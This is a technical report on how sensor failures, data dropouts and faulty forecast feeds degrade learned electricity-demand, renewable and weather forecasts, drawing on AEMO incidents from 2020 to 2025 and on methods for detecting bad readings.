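# Reliability of Learned Load and Weather Forecasts When Sensors Fail or Data Go Missing

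## How measurements reach load and weather forecasts

A load forecast estimates how much electricity a region's customers will draw at a given time, from five minutes to a week or more ahead. Grid operators need it because supply must match demand at every instant and large power stations take time to change their output. They also forecast the output of wind and solar farms, and both kinds of forecast depend on the weather forecast. Learned models now do much of this forecasting. They fit a relation between past measurements and what followed them, then apply it to live measurements.

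Live measurements can stop, freeze, drift, become noisy or arrive with the wrong timestamp. The model returns a forecast for any nine input numbers, whether or not they match actual conditions.

In this report, a *channel* is one stream of measurements fed to a model, such as the temperature at one station or the output of one wind farm. A *sensor fault* is any error in a measurement or its delivery, whether the cause is a broken thermometer or a dead communications line. A *dropout* is a period in which a channel delivers no new value.

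### From the meter to dispatch

At a substation in eastern Australia, equipment converts a power meter's reading into a digital message and sends it to the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs a power system with about 11 million customers. The message travels over SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system that carries measurements and commands between grid equipment and control rooms. A database at the receiving end stores the latest value of every channel. If the line went dead ten minutes ago, the database still holds the value from ten minutes ago. Unless something marks that value as old, it becomes a *stale value*, an old reading that the system still presents as current. SCADA systems commonly attach a quality tag to each reading for this purpose, but whether the tag reaches the forecasting model depends on who built the link.

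The reading is next used in *dispatch*, the calculation the operator repeats, every five minutes in Australia, to decide how much each power station should produce. WattClarity, a site that follows the Australian market, describes the steps in *(A first step into the complexities of) the Dispatch Interval* (2025). Just before a five-minute interval begins, AEMO takes a snapshot of the SCADA data, including the present output of each generating unit and the flows on the lines. It then calculates the network limits, many of which depend on live readings, and forecasts demand at the end of the interval. The optimiser, a linear program called the NEM Dispatch Engine, combines these with the generators' bids to produce prices and output targets. By WattClarity's rough count, the whole sequence takes about 35 seconds, during which nobody inspects a suspicious reading by eye, and the targets reach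 the power stations some 20 seconds into the interval they apply to.

The optimiser produces dispatch targets even when its constraints conflict. AEMO's *Dispatch information* explains that some combinations of constraints have no solution and that a failure to solve is unacceptable, so the engine puts a penalty price on each constraint and breaks those with the lowest penalties first. This is sensible for a market that must clear every five minutes, but it also means that a wrong demand figure will usually still produce a set of targets, as long as it is a number. For power stations under remote control, the automatic generation control system then moves output towards those targets without human intervention.

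Measurements from wind and solar farms also feed forecasts of how much those farms can generate. AEMO's *Dispatch procedure* (2024) sets a farm's available output at the lower of the maximum its owner bids and a forecast of what the wind or sun would allow. Either AEMO's own forecasting systems or the farm's owner may supply that forecast. SCADA is a primary input to AEMO's version, and the owner must repair failed SCADA as soon as possible. A telemetry failure can therefore distort both the estimate of the farm's present output and the forecast of what it could generate next.

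### AEMO's five-minute neural network

The best-documented demand model in this chain is a very small neural network that David Edelman built in 1997 for TransGrid, the New South Wales transmission company. AEMO later adapted it to forecast demand five minutes ahead. *Evaluation of Neural Network Models* (Hagenbuchner and Tsoi, 2016), a University of Wollongong review for the body that writes the market's rules, describes a network with nine inputs, one hidden layer of four neurons and one output. It has forty weights, not counting any constant terms. Each hidden neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. The output neuron does the same with the four hidden neurons' outputs.

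None of the nine inputs is a demand figure as such. Each is the logarithm of the ratio between one reading and the reading five minutes earlier:

u = log( D(t) / D(t − 5 min) )

If demand is flat, u is zero; if it rises, u is positive. At twenty past midnight the network needs eleven readings. Five come from today (0:00 to 0:20) and give four ratios. Six come from the same night a week earlier (0:00 to 0:25) and give five, the last of which covers the very step that the network has to forecast. (The worked table in the evaluation has the two columns the other way round. That looks like a slip, since a forecast made at 0:20 cannot use today's 0:25 reading.) The output y is a log ratio too, and the forecast follows from it:

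forecast demand = latest demand × exp(y)

There is no input for temperature, season, day of the week or time of day.

Under this formula, a sensor fault would distort the forecast in two ways. Suppose a region draws 8,000 MW and one metered component worth 400 MW drops out and counts as zero. The total now reads 7,600 MW, and because the forecast starts from that figure, it begins 400 MW too low before the network contributes anything. The newest ratio also becomes log(7,600/8,000), about −0.051, roughly ten times the size of an ordinary half-per-cent step, so the network responds to a drop in demand that never happened. When the component comes back, the network responds to a false surge of the same size.

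A frozen total is harder to notice. After five identical readings, all four of today's ratios are zero, as they would be on a calm night. The week-old ratios keep changing, so the forecast still moves a little and appears to be working, but every forecast starts from the same frozen total. If load is rising by 100 MW every five minutes in the morning, an hour's freeze leaves the forecast roughly 1,200 MW too low. A constant percentage bias cancels out of every ratio, but the final multiplication carries it in full into the forecast. Any bad reading left uncorrected in the archive affects the forecast again seven days later, when it enters the week-old window.

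Hagenbuchner and Tsoi did not study sensor faults, and they surmised that AEMO's measurement errors were small, quite possibly negligible, "except when the sensors malfunctioned". Several of the weaknesses they found are relevant to those malfunctions. The input window slides by a single reading, so most of the information is the same from one run to the next and an error at one step tends to recur at the next. Some of the trained weights are as large as 125.6, which they took as a sign of a problem with the data or the model. If a weight of that size is on an input link, it turns the false ratio of −0.051 into about −6.4 and drives the neuron to the flat end of its curve, where it barely responds to other inputs. The output can only range from −1 to +1, so the model cannot represent a fall in demand to less than about 37% of the last reading. They considered such falls exceptionally rare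 and associated them with grid failure, and pointed out that a grid failure is a bad time for the forecast to be wrong as well.

The nine-input network from 2016 is probably no longer running in that form. AEMO's procedure *Load Forecasting* (2023), revised in May of that year, attributes the five-minute forecasts to "statistical models" whose major factors are live metered load, weather and type of day. The 2016 network had no input for weather or type of day. The revision note lists changes to load forecasting in the dispatch period, which is consistent with a replacement, though AEMO does not name the old network or announce its retirement in the procedure. WattClarity mentions machine learning among the techniques behind the present forecast. The 2016 network is therefore best treated as a well-described example of its type.

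A load model without weather inputs can't account for the effect of weather on demand, but a broken weather feed doesn't affect it. Newer models draw on more inputs, which gives them more information but also means that more of their inputs can fail.

### Longer horizons and reserves

Demand forecasts for more than a few minutes ahead depend less on recent demand and more on weather. For the hours and days ahead, AEMO produces a new forecast every half-hour from a longer list of inputs: past and live metered load, past and forecast temperature and humidity, forecasts for the wind and solar farms outside central dispatch, forecasts of rooftop solar output, and the calendar (weekends, public and school holidays, daylight saving). AEMO's *Pre-dispatch procedure* (2025), which covers the half-hourly schedule up to the end of the next trading day, describes the accuracy of the demand forecast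 as highly dependent on the accuracy of the weather forecast. The schedule takes each generating unit's initial output from SCADA for its first half-hour only. A broken weather input can therefore cause errors much further ahead than a broken power meter, which mostly affects the near term.

The weather inputs are forecasts for particular locations. The 2023 procedure uses thirteen reference locations for New South Wales, but only one each for northern Queensland (Townsville), northern Tasmania (Launceston) and southern Tasmania (Hobart). Where an area has only one location, no others can offset its error. Coolangatta, on the state border, serves both southern Queensland and New South Wales, so a bad feed there would affect the forecasts for two regions.

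For each half-hour, AEMO publishes three demand forecasts, which it expects actual demand to exceed with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%. The 50% value sets the generation targets in the forward schedule. The 50% and 10% values are both used to calculate reserves, the spare capacity that the operator wants available in case demand runs high or a power station fails. AEMO does not use a separate model for the 10% value, but multiplies the 50% value by a scaling factor derived from the statistics of past loads and forecasts. If the factor is 1.08, a correct central forecast of 8,000 MW gives a high case of 8,640 MW. If a fault lowers the central forecast to 7,600 MW, the high case falls to 8,208 MW. The margin for uncertainty then shrinks from 640 MW to 608 MW, even though the forecast has become less reliable.

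AEMO's staff check the forecasts daily and adjust them by hand when they look unreasonable. They also review a region's forecast when its error exceeds a threshold for two consecutive half-hours. The thresholds range from 50 MW in Tasmania and South Australia to 150 MW in New South Wales. Because the error is calculated from metered demand, this review depends on the meters being accurate.

### Two designs of learned weather forecast

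Weather forecasts have a data path of their own, and it differs in one important respect. A conventional weather service does not pass raw station readings to its forecasting model. It first makes an *analysis*, a gridded estimate of the present state of the atmosphere from which the forecast starts. The method is *data assimilation*: the service takes a short forecast that it made some hours earlier, compares it with the new observations, and corrects it towards them according to how far it trusts each. For a single temperature the rule is

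analysis = earlier forecast + k × (observation − earlier forecast)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the observation becomes more trustworthy relative to the forecast. If the earlier forecast gives 20 °C, the thermometer reads 22 °C and k is 0.8, the analysis is 21.6 °C. If the thermometer is silent, the analysis stays at 20 °C, or moves a little because stations nearby pull on it. The real calculation does this for millions of values at once, but the consequence is the same. A missing observation leaves no hole in the grid. The estimate at that spot merely gets somewhat worse.

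In the first design of learned weather forecast, conventional assimilation still supplies such an analysis as the starting point, but a network replaces the physical equations that carry the atmosphere forward in time. Both of the big public services that have put learned global models into operation used this design. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made the single-forecast version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) operational in February 2025. In July it added a version that produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three systems into operation in December 2025. AIGFS produces a single forecast and is built on Google DeepMind's GraphCast network, AIGEFS produces an ensemble, and HGEFS pools that ensemble with NOAA's physics-based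 one. Services revise such models after launch, so a test result means little without the model's version number.

Losing a sensor affects a model of this design only indirectly, by making the analysis slightly less accurate. Data assimilation does not protect the model when the analysis itself is late or corrupt, because the model has nothing else to start from.

The second design takes observations directly, without a separate analysis. Examples include ECMWF's GraphDOP, which learns from observations alone, and Aardvark Weather, from a group led from the University of Cambridge, though Aardvark's developers did use conventional analyses in training. Both began as research systems, and none of the operational models above works this way. The design is attractive because it is fast and can use readings that conventional assimilation discards. In exchange, the network has to learn how much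 weight to give an instrument and what to fall back on when it stops reporting, which conventional assimilation handles by construction. Experiments that withhold observations measure how much losing them degrades the forecast under either design.

### One fault, several models

A single weather input can spread widely through AEMO's systems. *Recent Developments in Incorporating Weather for Operational Forecasting at AEMO* (Akman, 2025) reports that the operator takes hourly forecasts from four weather providers for 94 stations, and feeds data from two of the providers and 38 of the stations into its demand forecasting system. AEMO also receives live weather data from 187 wind and solar farms. Some of the incoming forecasts may come from learned models. AEMO's *Temperature Forecast Analysis for Winter 2023* (2024) listed "onboarding" a provider with AI-powered models among its initiatives,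 but Akman (2025) describes AEMO as still "considering" one.

Wind and solar forecasts use similar inputs. For each large wind farm, AEMO combines weather predictions with live SCADA readings of output, wind speed, wind direction and the number of turbines in service. For solar farms, the readings include sunlight and panel temperature. The forecasts used in dispatch have come from AEMO's own models since November 2022, as WattClarity's *Enhancement of ASEFS and AWEFS forecasts provided by AEMO* (2022) reported; an outside vendor supplied them before. For farms inside central dispatch, the forecast limits how much the farm can be asked to produce. For farms outside it, AEMO subtracts the forecast from expected demand. If the forecast wind speed is too high, AEMO can therefore overestimate supply from the first group and underestimate the demand left after subtracting the second group's output.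 Both errors push it towards scheduling too little generation from other sources.

Rooftop solar had 22,780 MW of capacity in Akman's figures, more than wind or large solar, but AEMO does not meter it directly. The operator estimates its output from a sample of household systems, the installed capacity in each postcode and weather data. So the "actual" value that might be used to check a rooftop forecast also comes from a model, whose own inputs can fail.

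Heat is the worst case because it affects both demand and supply. Hot weather raises demand for cooling, and above a certain temperature wind turbines reduce their output or shut down to prevent damage. On 16 December 2024, Victoria's wind farms produced 1,263 MW less than forecast a day ahead and 983 MW less than forecast half an hour ahead, which Akman attributed to high-temperature cut-out. If temperature readings were a few degrees too low on such a day, forecasts could underestimate demand and overestimate wind output at the same time.

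Another of his cases, from New South Wales on 14 March 2024, shows how strongly demand follows temperature. AEMO ran twelve versions of the day's weather through its demand model. One had Sydney peaking at 30 °C before a cool change at 2 pm, and another had it peaking at 33 °C with a later and sharper change. The resulting demand forecasts spanned about 1,500 MW. The change actually came at 1:30 pm, and demand ended up about 600 MW below the main day-ahead forecast. No sensor failed that day, and the differences came from ordinary weather uncertainty, but they show that a temperature channel that is wrong by three degrees, or accurate but half an hour late, can significantly affect a demand forecast.

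### What a model receives when a reading is missing

A network like Edelman's has nine inputs, and each must contain a number. When a reading is missing, other software, often written years earlier by someone else for another purpose, fills the gap before the model runs. It usually inserts a zero, an average, the last good reading or a *placeholder value*, which is a number such as 0 or −9999 that a data system writes to mark a missing reading.

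Different substitutes for a missing reading produce different errors. For example, a temperature channel might have a long-run average of 18 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C, on an afternoon when the true temperature is 38 °C. Most pipelines subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation before the model runs. A zero written before that step means 0 °C, three standard deviations below average. If the zero is written afterward, it means 18 °C, which looks ordinary but is 20 degrees too low. The last good reading, from nine in the morning, might be 24 °C. A placeholder of −9999 becomes a value about 1,670 standard deviations below average, far outside the training data.

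An absurd value such as −9999 is in some ways the safest, because a simple range check will catch it. If it is included in a sum, it does more damage, but the error may still be noticeable. In the 8,000 MW example above, it would make the regional total negative, and a negative ratio has no logarithm. Plausible values are harder to check. A solar farm correctly reads zero every night, but a zero at noon might mean a failed link, a tripped farm or an instruction to switch off, and the cause can't be determined from the reading alone.

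Repeating the last reading is probably the most natural choice for a grid, because very little changes over five minutes, but it goes badly wrong over longer periods. *Intermittent Generator Forum*, an undated set of AEMO slides, describes how the forward schedules treat farms that have no forecast model yet. The schedules use the farm's measured output at the start of the run for every period, so a solar farm producing 80 MW at noon appears at 80 MW at midnight. AEMO called this obviously incorrect for solar and set up simplified forecasting models before new solar farms start commissioning.

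## What has failed in grid operation

AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews 18 failures between January 2021 and November 2023 in the systems that carry measurements around the grid of eastern and southern Australia. In South Australia, a contractor removing old equipment cut a cable that was still in use. Two construction jobs, one in Victoria and one in Tasmania, damaged the fibre cables across Bass Strait, and AEMO stopped receiving measurements from Tasmania. Staff at Transgrid, the New South Wales transmission company, applied a change to their live system that they had meant for an offline copy. Software bugs, failed drives and failed network switches caused many of the others, and none of the 18 began with a broken sensor.

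The review left out faults at individual generators, such as a jammed wind gauge at one wind farm. Still, most of the incidents it covers cut off a whole company's or region's channels at once, which suggests that a realistic test of a forecast should include that kind of loss.

Backup systems failed in 16 of the 18 cases, and AEMO calls this the predominant factor in the loss of data. When a backup works, AEMO keeps receiving data and there is usually nothing to investigate, so investigated outages are mostly cases where the backup failed, and 16 in 18 should not be read as the failure rate of backups in general. AEMO's *Final Report* (2021), on the outage of January 2021, mentions a backup that worked in March 2020, when a connection fault crashed a control-room application and a second session took over as designed.

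The 16 cases are useful as examples of how a backup can share a fault with the system it protects. In May 2022, planned work on one of the two data links between a Victorian network company and AEMO took down both. In another case, a firmware bug stopped the main network switch and blocked the handover to the spare.

Five of the 18 failures raised no alarm, and control-room staff had to notice them by eye. These were four of the six incidents that AEMO classes as major and one of the other twelve. The numbers are small, and either factor could explain the other. A fault that nobody notices has longer to spread, and a fault big enough to disable a SCADA system can disable its alarms too. In seven cases a control room did not know that someone was working on the system, which AEMO thinks delayed the recovery. Seven incidents breached AEMO's data standard, six of them after April 2023, when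 AEMO cut the longest permitted outage of dispatch data from two hours to 30 minutes.

### Lost measurements

The most widespread of the 18 was the loss of all AEMO's SCADA data on 24 January 2021. At 13:44 an operator in the New South Wales control room silenced a repeating alarm, a routine action, and did it again about 25 seconds later. A software bug corrupted the record of those actions as the system copied it to the standby servers. This copying kept the servers at two sites identical so that one could take over from another, but it also spread the fault to both sites. Queues of failed copies built up, and the communication links began to drop out. Four days earlier, AEMO had reported a possible bug to the software's vendor, General Electric, which had recommended a patch that AEMO planned to install in March.

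There was plenty of warning. Data on one server was already running 15.7 seconds late at 13:47, but nobody had set an alarm for such delays. At 15:17 Snowy Hydro, a generating company, told AEMO that its control signals had been arriving late since about 13:56. By 15:46 all the SCADA data had failed, become suspect or slowed severely. Almost two hours had passed between the first measurable symptom and the full failure. (The final report also gives this gap as 81 minutes and as 29 minutes, but its own timeline supports neither.)

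AEMO's *Preliminary Report* (2021) puts the outage at 70 minutes, with normal operation back by 16:56, while the final report puts it at around 55. The two figures use different end points. According to the final report's timeline, data began to update normally at 16:41, 55 minutes after the failure, and the Queensland control room was back to normal by 16:45. A restart in New South Wales then restored the spare capacity at 16:56. Short interruptions had been occurring since 14:11, so the trouble for a forecasting model started well before either count begins.

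The forecasts that depended on this data fared very differently:

- The half-hourly demand forecasts replaced metered load with an estimate built from the generators' dispatch targets. AEMO found the effect on the two runs completed this way to be minimal.
- The five-minute demand forecaster stopped updating and produced suspect values, so dispatch switched to a backup based on past demand and the previous interval's supply. AEMO thought the loss of accuracy was moderate. The forecasts for South Australia, Tasmania and Victoria strayed from the usual afternoon ramp.
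- For 63 wind and solar sites, AEMO's models fell back on weather predictions alone whenever the live readings were suspect.
- Eleven other sites, whose forecasts came straight from SCADA, kept their last target.
- Forecasts that farm owners produced with their own systems carried on as normal.

Dispatch kept running, but partly on stale values. It generally assumed that each generator under its control had reached its previous target, and for other inputs it could reuse the last good reading for up to 72 hours. The ratings used in two central Queensland network limits normally change with live readings, but they froze at their last good values. Those limits held back several generators, and the Queensland price reached $15,000 per MWh for one five-minute interval. AEMO also lost the ability to adjust generators remotely every few seconds, and asked their operators to follow the targets manually.

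Mains frequency gives a rough idea of how wrong those targets were. It rises above 50 Hz when generation exceeds demand, and that afternoon it peaked at about 50.16 Hz. Many generators cut their output automatically when frequency rises, and at the peak of this response they were producing about 1,157 MW less than their targets. This suggests that the targets exceeded what the system needed by roughly 1,000 MW. That figure includes errors in the wind and solar forecasts and the effect of generators missing their targets, as well as any error in the demand forecast.

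The grid stayed secure and AEMO did not suspend the market, but the timing was fortunate. Several transmission lines tripped near a bushfire in South Australia at 16:43, just as the data was coming back. AEMO noted that it would have had to suspend the market if it had needed to direct generators in response.

Victoria then lost its data twice. On 16 February 2021, a server at AusNet, the state's transmission operator, failed at 04:59 when its solid-state drive exceeded a built-in limit on operating hours. The other servers had the same type of drive, and all had failed the same way by 07:00. The outage lasted about an hour, and AEMO saw no gross dispatch errors.

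The failure of 22 April 2023 was far longer, with normal visibility taking more than 13 hours to return. AEMO's *Final Report* (2024) traces it to the firmware bug that disabled AusNet's main switch and prevented it from handing over to the spare. All data from the Victorian transmission network stopped at 15:46. At 16:20 AEMO suspended the Victorian market, setting prices from a prepared schedule instead of from bids until 17:00 the next day. AEMO paid generators about $267,000 in compensation for costs that the scheduled prices did not cover.

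That evening also brought a real case of the partial dropout described earlier, in which one component of a demand total goes missing. Between 18:48 and 19:34, the calculated demand for Victoria jumped up and down by about 200 MW several times, mainly because the software was switching between live readings from two hydroelectric stations and a default value as the data link dropped out and recovered. Even AEMO, which runs the system, apparently found it hard to establish what the software had substituted for the missing readings. In its preliminary report, AEMO said the software was holding the stations' last targets, and it corrected this only in its final report, a year after the event.

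The jumps did not reach dispatch or the five-minute and half-hour averages that feed the demand forecasts. AEMO still removed the affected periods from the data it uses to train forecasting models. Otherwise, a later model could have learned from swings in demand that never happened.

### Wrong measurements

On 28 January 2020, bad data from one solar farm, Bomen, disabled the five-minute demand forecast for all of New South Wales. The farm's output fed into the state's demand figure, and its suspect readings caused that figure to fail. According to AEMO, dispatch then switched to the same backup it would use a year later, and the gap between scheduled generation and actual demand grew. Staff noticed the suspect forecasts at 17:15 and tried several fixes without success. At 18:30 they moved operations to the Queensland site, and the forecast recovered. Frequency had been above 50.15 Hz, the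 top of its normal range, for about 28 minutes, although no power station or line had failed.

Of these incidents, this one is the most relevant to what happens to a forecast when one input goes bad. The software rejected the total instead of counting the bad component as zero. That was the more cautious choice, but it meant that a fault in one small component left the region without its main forecast. The backup may also have prolonged the error. It starts from the previous interval's supply, so if too much generation is running, some of the excess can carry over into the next estimate of demand.

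The same backup served every region during the January 2021 outage, and frequency then spent only about four seconds above 50.15 Hz, probably in part because many more generators had begun to respond automatically to frequency under a March 2020 rule. The damage from a failed forecast therefore depends partly on how much error the grid can absorb, so an incident's severity is a poor measure of the forecast error behind it.

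In another case, wrong readings affected dispatch without passing through the demand forecast. On 17 June 2021, AusNet was replacing metering equipment on transformers at Dederang, a substation in Victoria. AEMO had approved the work on the understanding that it would affect one piece of equipment at a time, according to its *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021). From about 12:10, readings from more than one transformer became suspect. AEMO's staff typed in replacement values for real power, but until 12:29 they did not replace the readings for reactive power, which does no useful work but still loads the equipment.

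Meanwhile, dispatch used the bad values to calculate a limit meant to protect one of the transformers from overload. The Victorian price rose from $204 per MWh to $15,000 in one interval, and then to a nominal $1.4 million. The market's price cap was $15,000, so the larger figure reflects the optimiser's penalty prices for broken constraints. The planned flow between Victoria and New South Wales also went from almost zero to 548 MW within 20 minutes.

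An automatic check on sudden changes in prices and flows flagged the intervals for review. AEMO then replaced the prices in four of them with those from the last correct interval, although it was unsure whether the bad readings had caused the unusual results in the first of the four. It did this between 12:34 and 12:46, after all four intervals had ended. The correction therefore changed what companies paid and received, but not the targets already sent to power stations.

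Accurate values can also be matched to the wrong data points. On 25 October 2023, a new script for building a database misaligned 81 of about 12,000 data points exchanged with Powerlink, the Queensland transmission company. Most of the 81 were control signals to generators, and AEMO temporarily lost automatic frequency control in Queensland. The same mistake in a forecast's inputs could assign accurate, up-to-date readings to the wrong power station. AEMO also lists a case from September 2022 in which planned work at Transgrid caused incorrect readings and dispatch errors, but gives few details.

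### Faulty forecast feeds

According to WattClarity, the first trials of wind and solar farms supplying their own forecasts began in March 2018, with the aim of getting more accurate forecasts into dispatch. Many owners buy these forecasts from specialist firms, so a single firm may forecast for dozens of farms. This arrangement seemed to be a strength during the January 2021 outage because the forecasts did not rely on AEMO's SCADA, but it caused the problem on 19 August 2025.

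At 11:45 that morning, a software update at one forecast provider set the available output of 34 wind and solar plants to zero. AEMO's dispatch process used the zeros, gave the plants targets of 0 MW, and scheduled other generators to replace their output. But the plants kept running at close to their previous output. *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (McArdle, 2025) explains that dispatch had placed no cap on them, so they could produce whatever the wind and sun allowed. The grid therefore received both their output and the replacement power. If the plants had followed their targets, supply would have stayed roughly in balance and the main loss would have been unused wind and solar energy.

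Frequency rose within minutes, from 50.027 Hz at 11:44 to 50.151 Hz at 11:52:44, the first reading outside the normal range (WattClarity, *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike*, 2025). It peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06, according to an AEMO report quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025).

The provider found the error and withdrew all its forecasts, so AEMO's systems automatically switched to AEMO's own. AEMO also increased the amount of generation held ready to reduce output. By AEMO's count, frequency returned to the normal range after 1,139 seconds, or about 19 minutes. AEMO kept the affected plants on its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the risk had passed. The provider changed how it releases software.

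AEMO gives two figures for the surplus. Its frequency report for the third quarter of 2025 mentions a total error of about 1,700 MW "at one point". Its formal declaration of 27 November, which McArdle reproduces, gives a surplus of about 1,550 MW for the whole incident, which it dates from 11:45 to 12:15. AEMO does not explain the difference in either text. Most likely, 1,700 MW was a brief peak, found by adding up how far each plant was above its target, and 1,550 MW describes the event more generally. That would make the figures compatible, but AEMO's wording does not confirm it. AEMO has also published a full incident report, *Self-forecasting errors and frequency excursion on 19 August 2025*, which WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025) announced. WattClarity estimates that the frequency was outside its normal range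 for about 25 minutes.

No measurement was lost or wrong that day. Each zero was a legitimate value on its own, so a check of one plant at a time could have passed every one of them, even though 34 plants are very unlikely to lose all their wind and sun at the same moment around midday. AEMO attributes the zeros to the software update, and none of these accounts attributes them to the forecasting model, which may have been working properly. Someone assessing the service by the model's accuracy on past data would have had no warning of this failure.

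AEMO's frequency report calls the event a system-level failure beyond its control. The rules set no explicit limit on how far frequency may move in such a case, and AEMO has asked the panel responsible for reliability standards to consider setting one.

### Correct data, wrong forecast

Forecast errors can be just as large without a data failure. In its account of the Victorian wind shortfall of December 2024 and the early cool change in Sydney in March 2024, both described earlier, AEMO attributes the errors to the turbines and the weather, not to lost or corrupted data.

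Investigators can therefore learn little about an error's cause from its size. To tell the two causes apart, they need a record of the inputs the model received, to compare with what the instruments measured or what the weather provider issued. The two causes need different fixes, because a second data link would not have changed the Sydney forecast, and a better weather model would not have prevented the zeros in August 2025.

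A temperature forecast that is three degrees too high is a wrong input to a demand model, whether the cause is weather that was hard to predict or a software bug. An ordinary test on past days includes the hard-to-predict weather, provided it uses the forecasts issued at the time. But it will include few faults or none, particularly if someone has cleaned the data first, as AEMO did after the Victorian outage. A model's usual accuracy figures therefore reflect the effect of weather forecast errors much better than the effect of faulty inputs.

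### Limits of the public record

Nearly all of these cases come from AEMO, partly because Australian rules require it to report. The electricity rules for the eastern and southern states oblige it to review significant incidents, and its *Incident reports* page cites a similar duty to publish its findings in Western Australia, where it also runs the power system. For its 2024 review, AEMO looked for published SCADA failures in Europe and North America and found little, because most operators keep such reports confidential. It also spoke to operators in California, Texas, Ireland, Great Britain and Germany, and concluded from its discussions abroad that SCADA failures happen in other countries too, but that working backups often contain them. That may be true, but it rests on private conversations, and outsiders have no list of incidents to check it against. Because operators elsewhere publish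 so little, the number of Australian cases is weak evidence that Australia's systems are worse.

The Australian reports have gaps too. AEMO complained that accounts of the 18 incidents varied widely in detail, and that the root cause of at least five was found very late or not at all. It also withheld findings that might help an attacker. The reports concentrate on prices, frequency and how long the outage lasted, because the rules require that information, and they include a few sentences at most on forecast accuracy.

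Learned models rarely appear in this material. The five-minute demand forecaster that failed in January 2020 and January 2021 may have been the small neural network described earlier, since AEMO adapted that network for the same job, but the incident report does not identify the model. The report also omits the inputs the forecaster received as the data deteriorated and the forecasts it produced before dispatch stopped using them, so it doesn't show whether the model forecast poorly from stale values or the surrounding software rejected its output as a precaution.

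AEMO also could not say how much accuracy its demand forecasts lost in January 2021, because the outage had removed the demand readings needed to check them. It had the same problem with its forecasts for the 63 wind and solar sites. The network companies' own systems kept running, so their records might have filled some of the gap, but AEMO considered the comparison impractical for the wind and solar sites. Operators can measure how an outage of this kind affects forecasts only if someone has kept a separate copy of the readings.

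## Detecting bad, late and missing measurements

In five of AEMO's 18 SCADA failures, control-room staff had to notice the problem by eye. Software can check every reading before a forecasting model uses it, usually starting with the simplest tests. These use the quality flag and timestamp that come with the reading. Later tests need the channel's recent history, then readings from other sensors, and finally a model of the grid or the atmosphere.

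Any of these tests can also reject a correct reading, and the forecasting system then has to use an estimate instead. Such rejections are most likely in unusual conditions, when estimates are least reliable.

### Quality flags and timestamps

A quality-flag check uses a reading only if its SCADA tag marks it as good. This works for faults that the equipment detects itself, such as a dead link. It misses a jammed wind gauge with a working transmitter, because the readings are still tagged as good. The check is also useless if the tags don't reach the model and untagged readings are treated as good. The harm from a false alarm depends on what else the software rejects along with the reading. In January 2020, suspect data from one solar farm invalidated the demand total for all of New South Wales.

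The next check is the reading's age, the present time minus the time of measurement. A sensible limit is a few times the channel's normal reporting interval. This is the most direct way to catch stale values, and it is routinely needed. Global-Roam's *Licensed Software* (2026), a status page from the company behind WattClarity, describes an evening when no new AEMO market data arrived between about 7:55 pm and 8:37 pm. Later that night, some data arrived up to 50 minutes late. The company warned that its programs may have shown stale data or "Files are out of date" messages. It traced the delay to AEMO's file delivery systems and saw the same delay in AEMO's public files, so a second subscription to those files would not have helped.

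An age check fails if a device along the way stamps old values with the current time. It can also reject good data from channels that send a reading only when the value changes, since an old timestamp may be normal on a quiet night. A regular message confirming that the device is working, sent whether or not the value has changed, solves this second problem.

### Limits on size, speed and repetition

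A range check rejects values outside fixed limits. *Quality Control in UFO*, from the Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation, a US research partnership, gives a sample configuration that accepts readings between 100 and 500 from a satellite microwave sensor. If the unit is kelvin, as is usual for such instruments, the range is about −173 °C to 227 °C. Limits this wide reject a placeholder value of −9999 and almost never reject a correct reading, but they easily miss an error of 20 degrees. Tighter limits for each month and hour would catch more errors, but if they are based on past extremes, they will also reject the first correct reading that breaks a record.

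A rate-of-change check compares each reading with the one before it:

|x(t) − x(t − 1)| > limit

In the earlier example of an 8,000 MW region, an ordinary five-minute step was about 40 MW, so a limit of 200 MW would catch the loss of a 400 MW component. A step limit would never catch a thermometer that drifts by a hundredth of a degree a day. Real events, such as a power station tripping or a cool change reaching a city, can also trigger false alarms. A false alarm can last a long time if the software compares each new reading with the last one it accepted. After a genuine 400 MW drop, every later reading is still 400 MW away from the old level, so the software keeps rejecting correct data. It needs a rule for ending the rejections, such as accepting the new level after several readings that agree with each other.

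A check for frozen values raises an alarm after a set number of identical readings in a row. The right number depends on the channel. A regional demand total in megawatts rarely repeats exactly, so two or three repeats are suspicious. A thermometer that reports in tenths of a degree might repeat its last value 30% of the time. If the repeats were independent, six repeats in a row would occur by chance about once in 1,400 readings, or every five days with five-minute data. Requiring twelve repeats would reduce this to about once in 18 years for one channel, but detecting a real freeze would take an hour instead of half an hour. In practice, repeats cluster in still weather, so false alarms would be more common than these rates.

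In the earlier example of a frozen demand total, the extra half-hour would raise the error at the time of the alarm from 600 MW to 1,200 MW.

### A solar farm generating at night

Some values are plausible in general but impossible at a particular time. In May 2026, the Wellington North solar farm in New South Wales reportedly showed a constant output of 208 MW overnight. WattClarity's *Suspected (data?) glitch(es) at Wellington North Solar Farm* (2026) dates the behaviour to Saturday 23 May and the days before it. The title suggests that a data glitch was suspected but not confirmed as the cause.

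Open Electricity's *Wellington North* lists the farm's grid connection at 330 MW, so a reading of 208 MW would pass any reasonable range check. A constant value also passes a rate-of-change check after the first reading. A frozen-value check is the one simple test that should catch this fault, but solar farms produce long runs of zeros every night, and an engineer tired of the resulting alarms may well switch the check off after sunset and miss the fault.

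A better rule uses the sun's position, which software can calculate for any place and time without a sensor. If the sun is well below the horizon and output is more than a few megawatts, the reading is almost certainly wrong. The rule needs a small allowance because a solar farm may draw a little power at night and a meter may not settle at exactly zero. Weather services use similar rules. The *IFS Documentation* (2026) for ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System, lists solar elevation among the variables available for its rejection rules. These rules also discard satellite measurements of ocean wind wherever the model has more than 1% sea ice.

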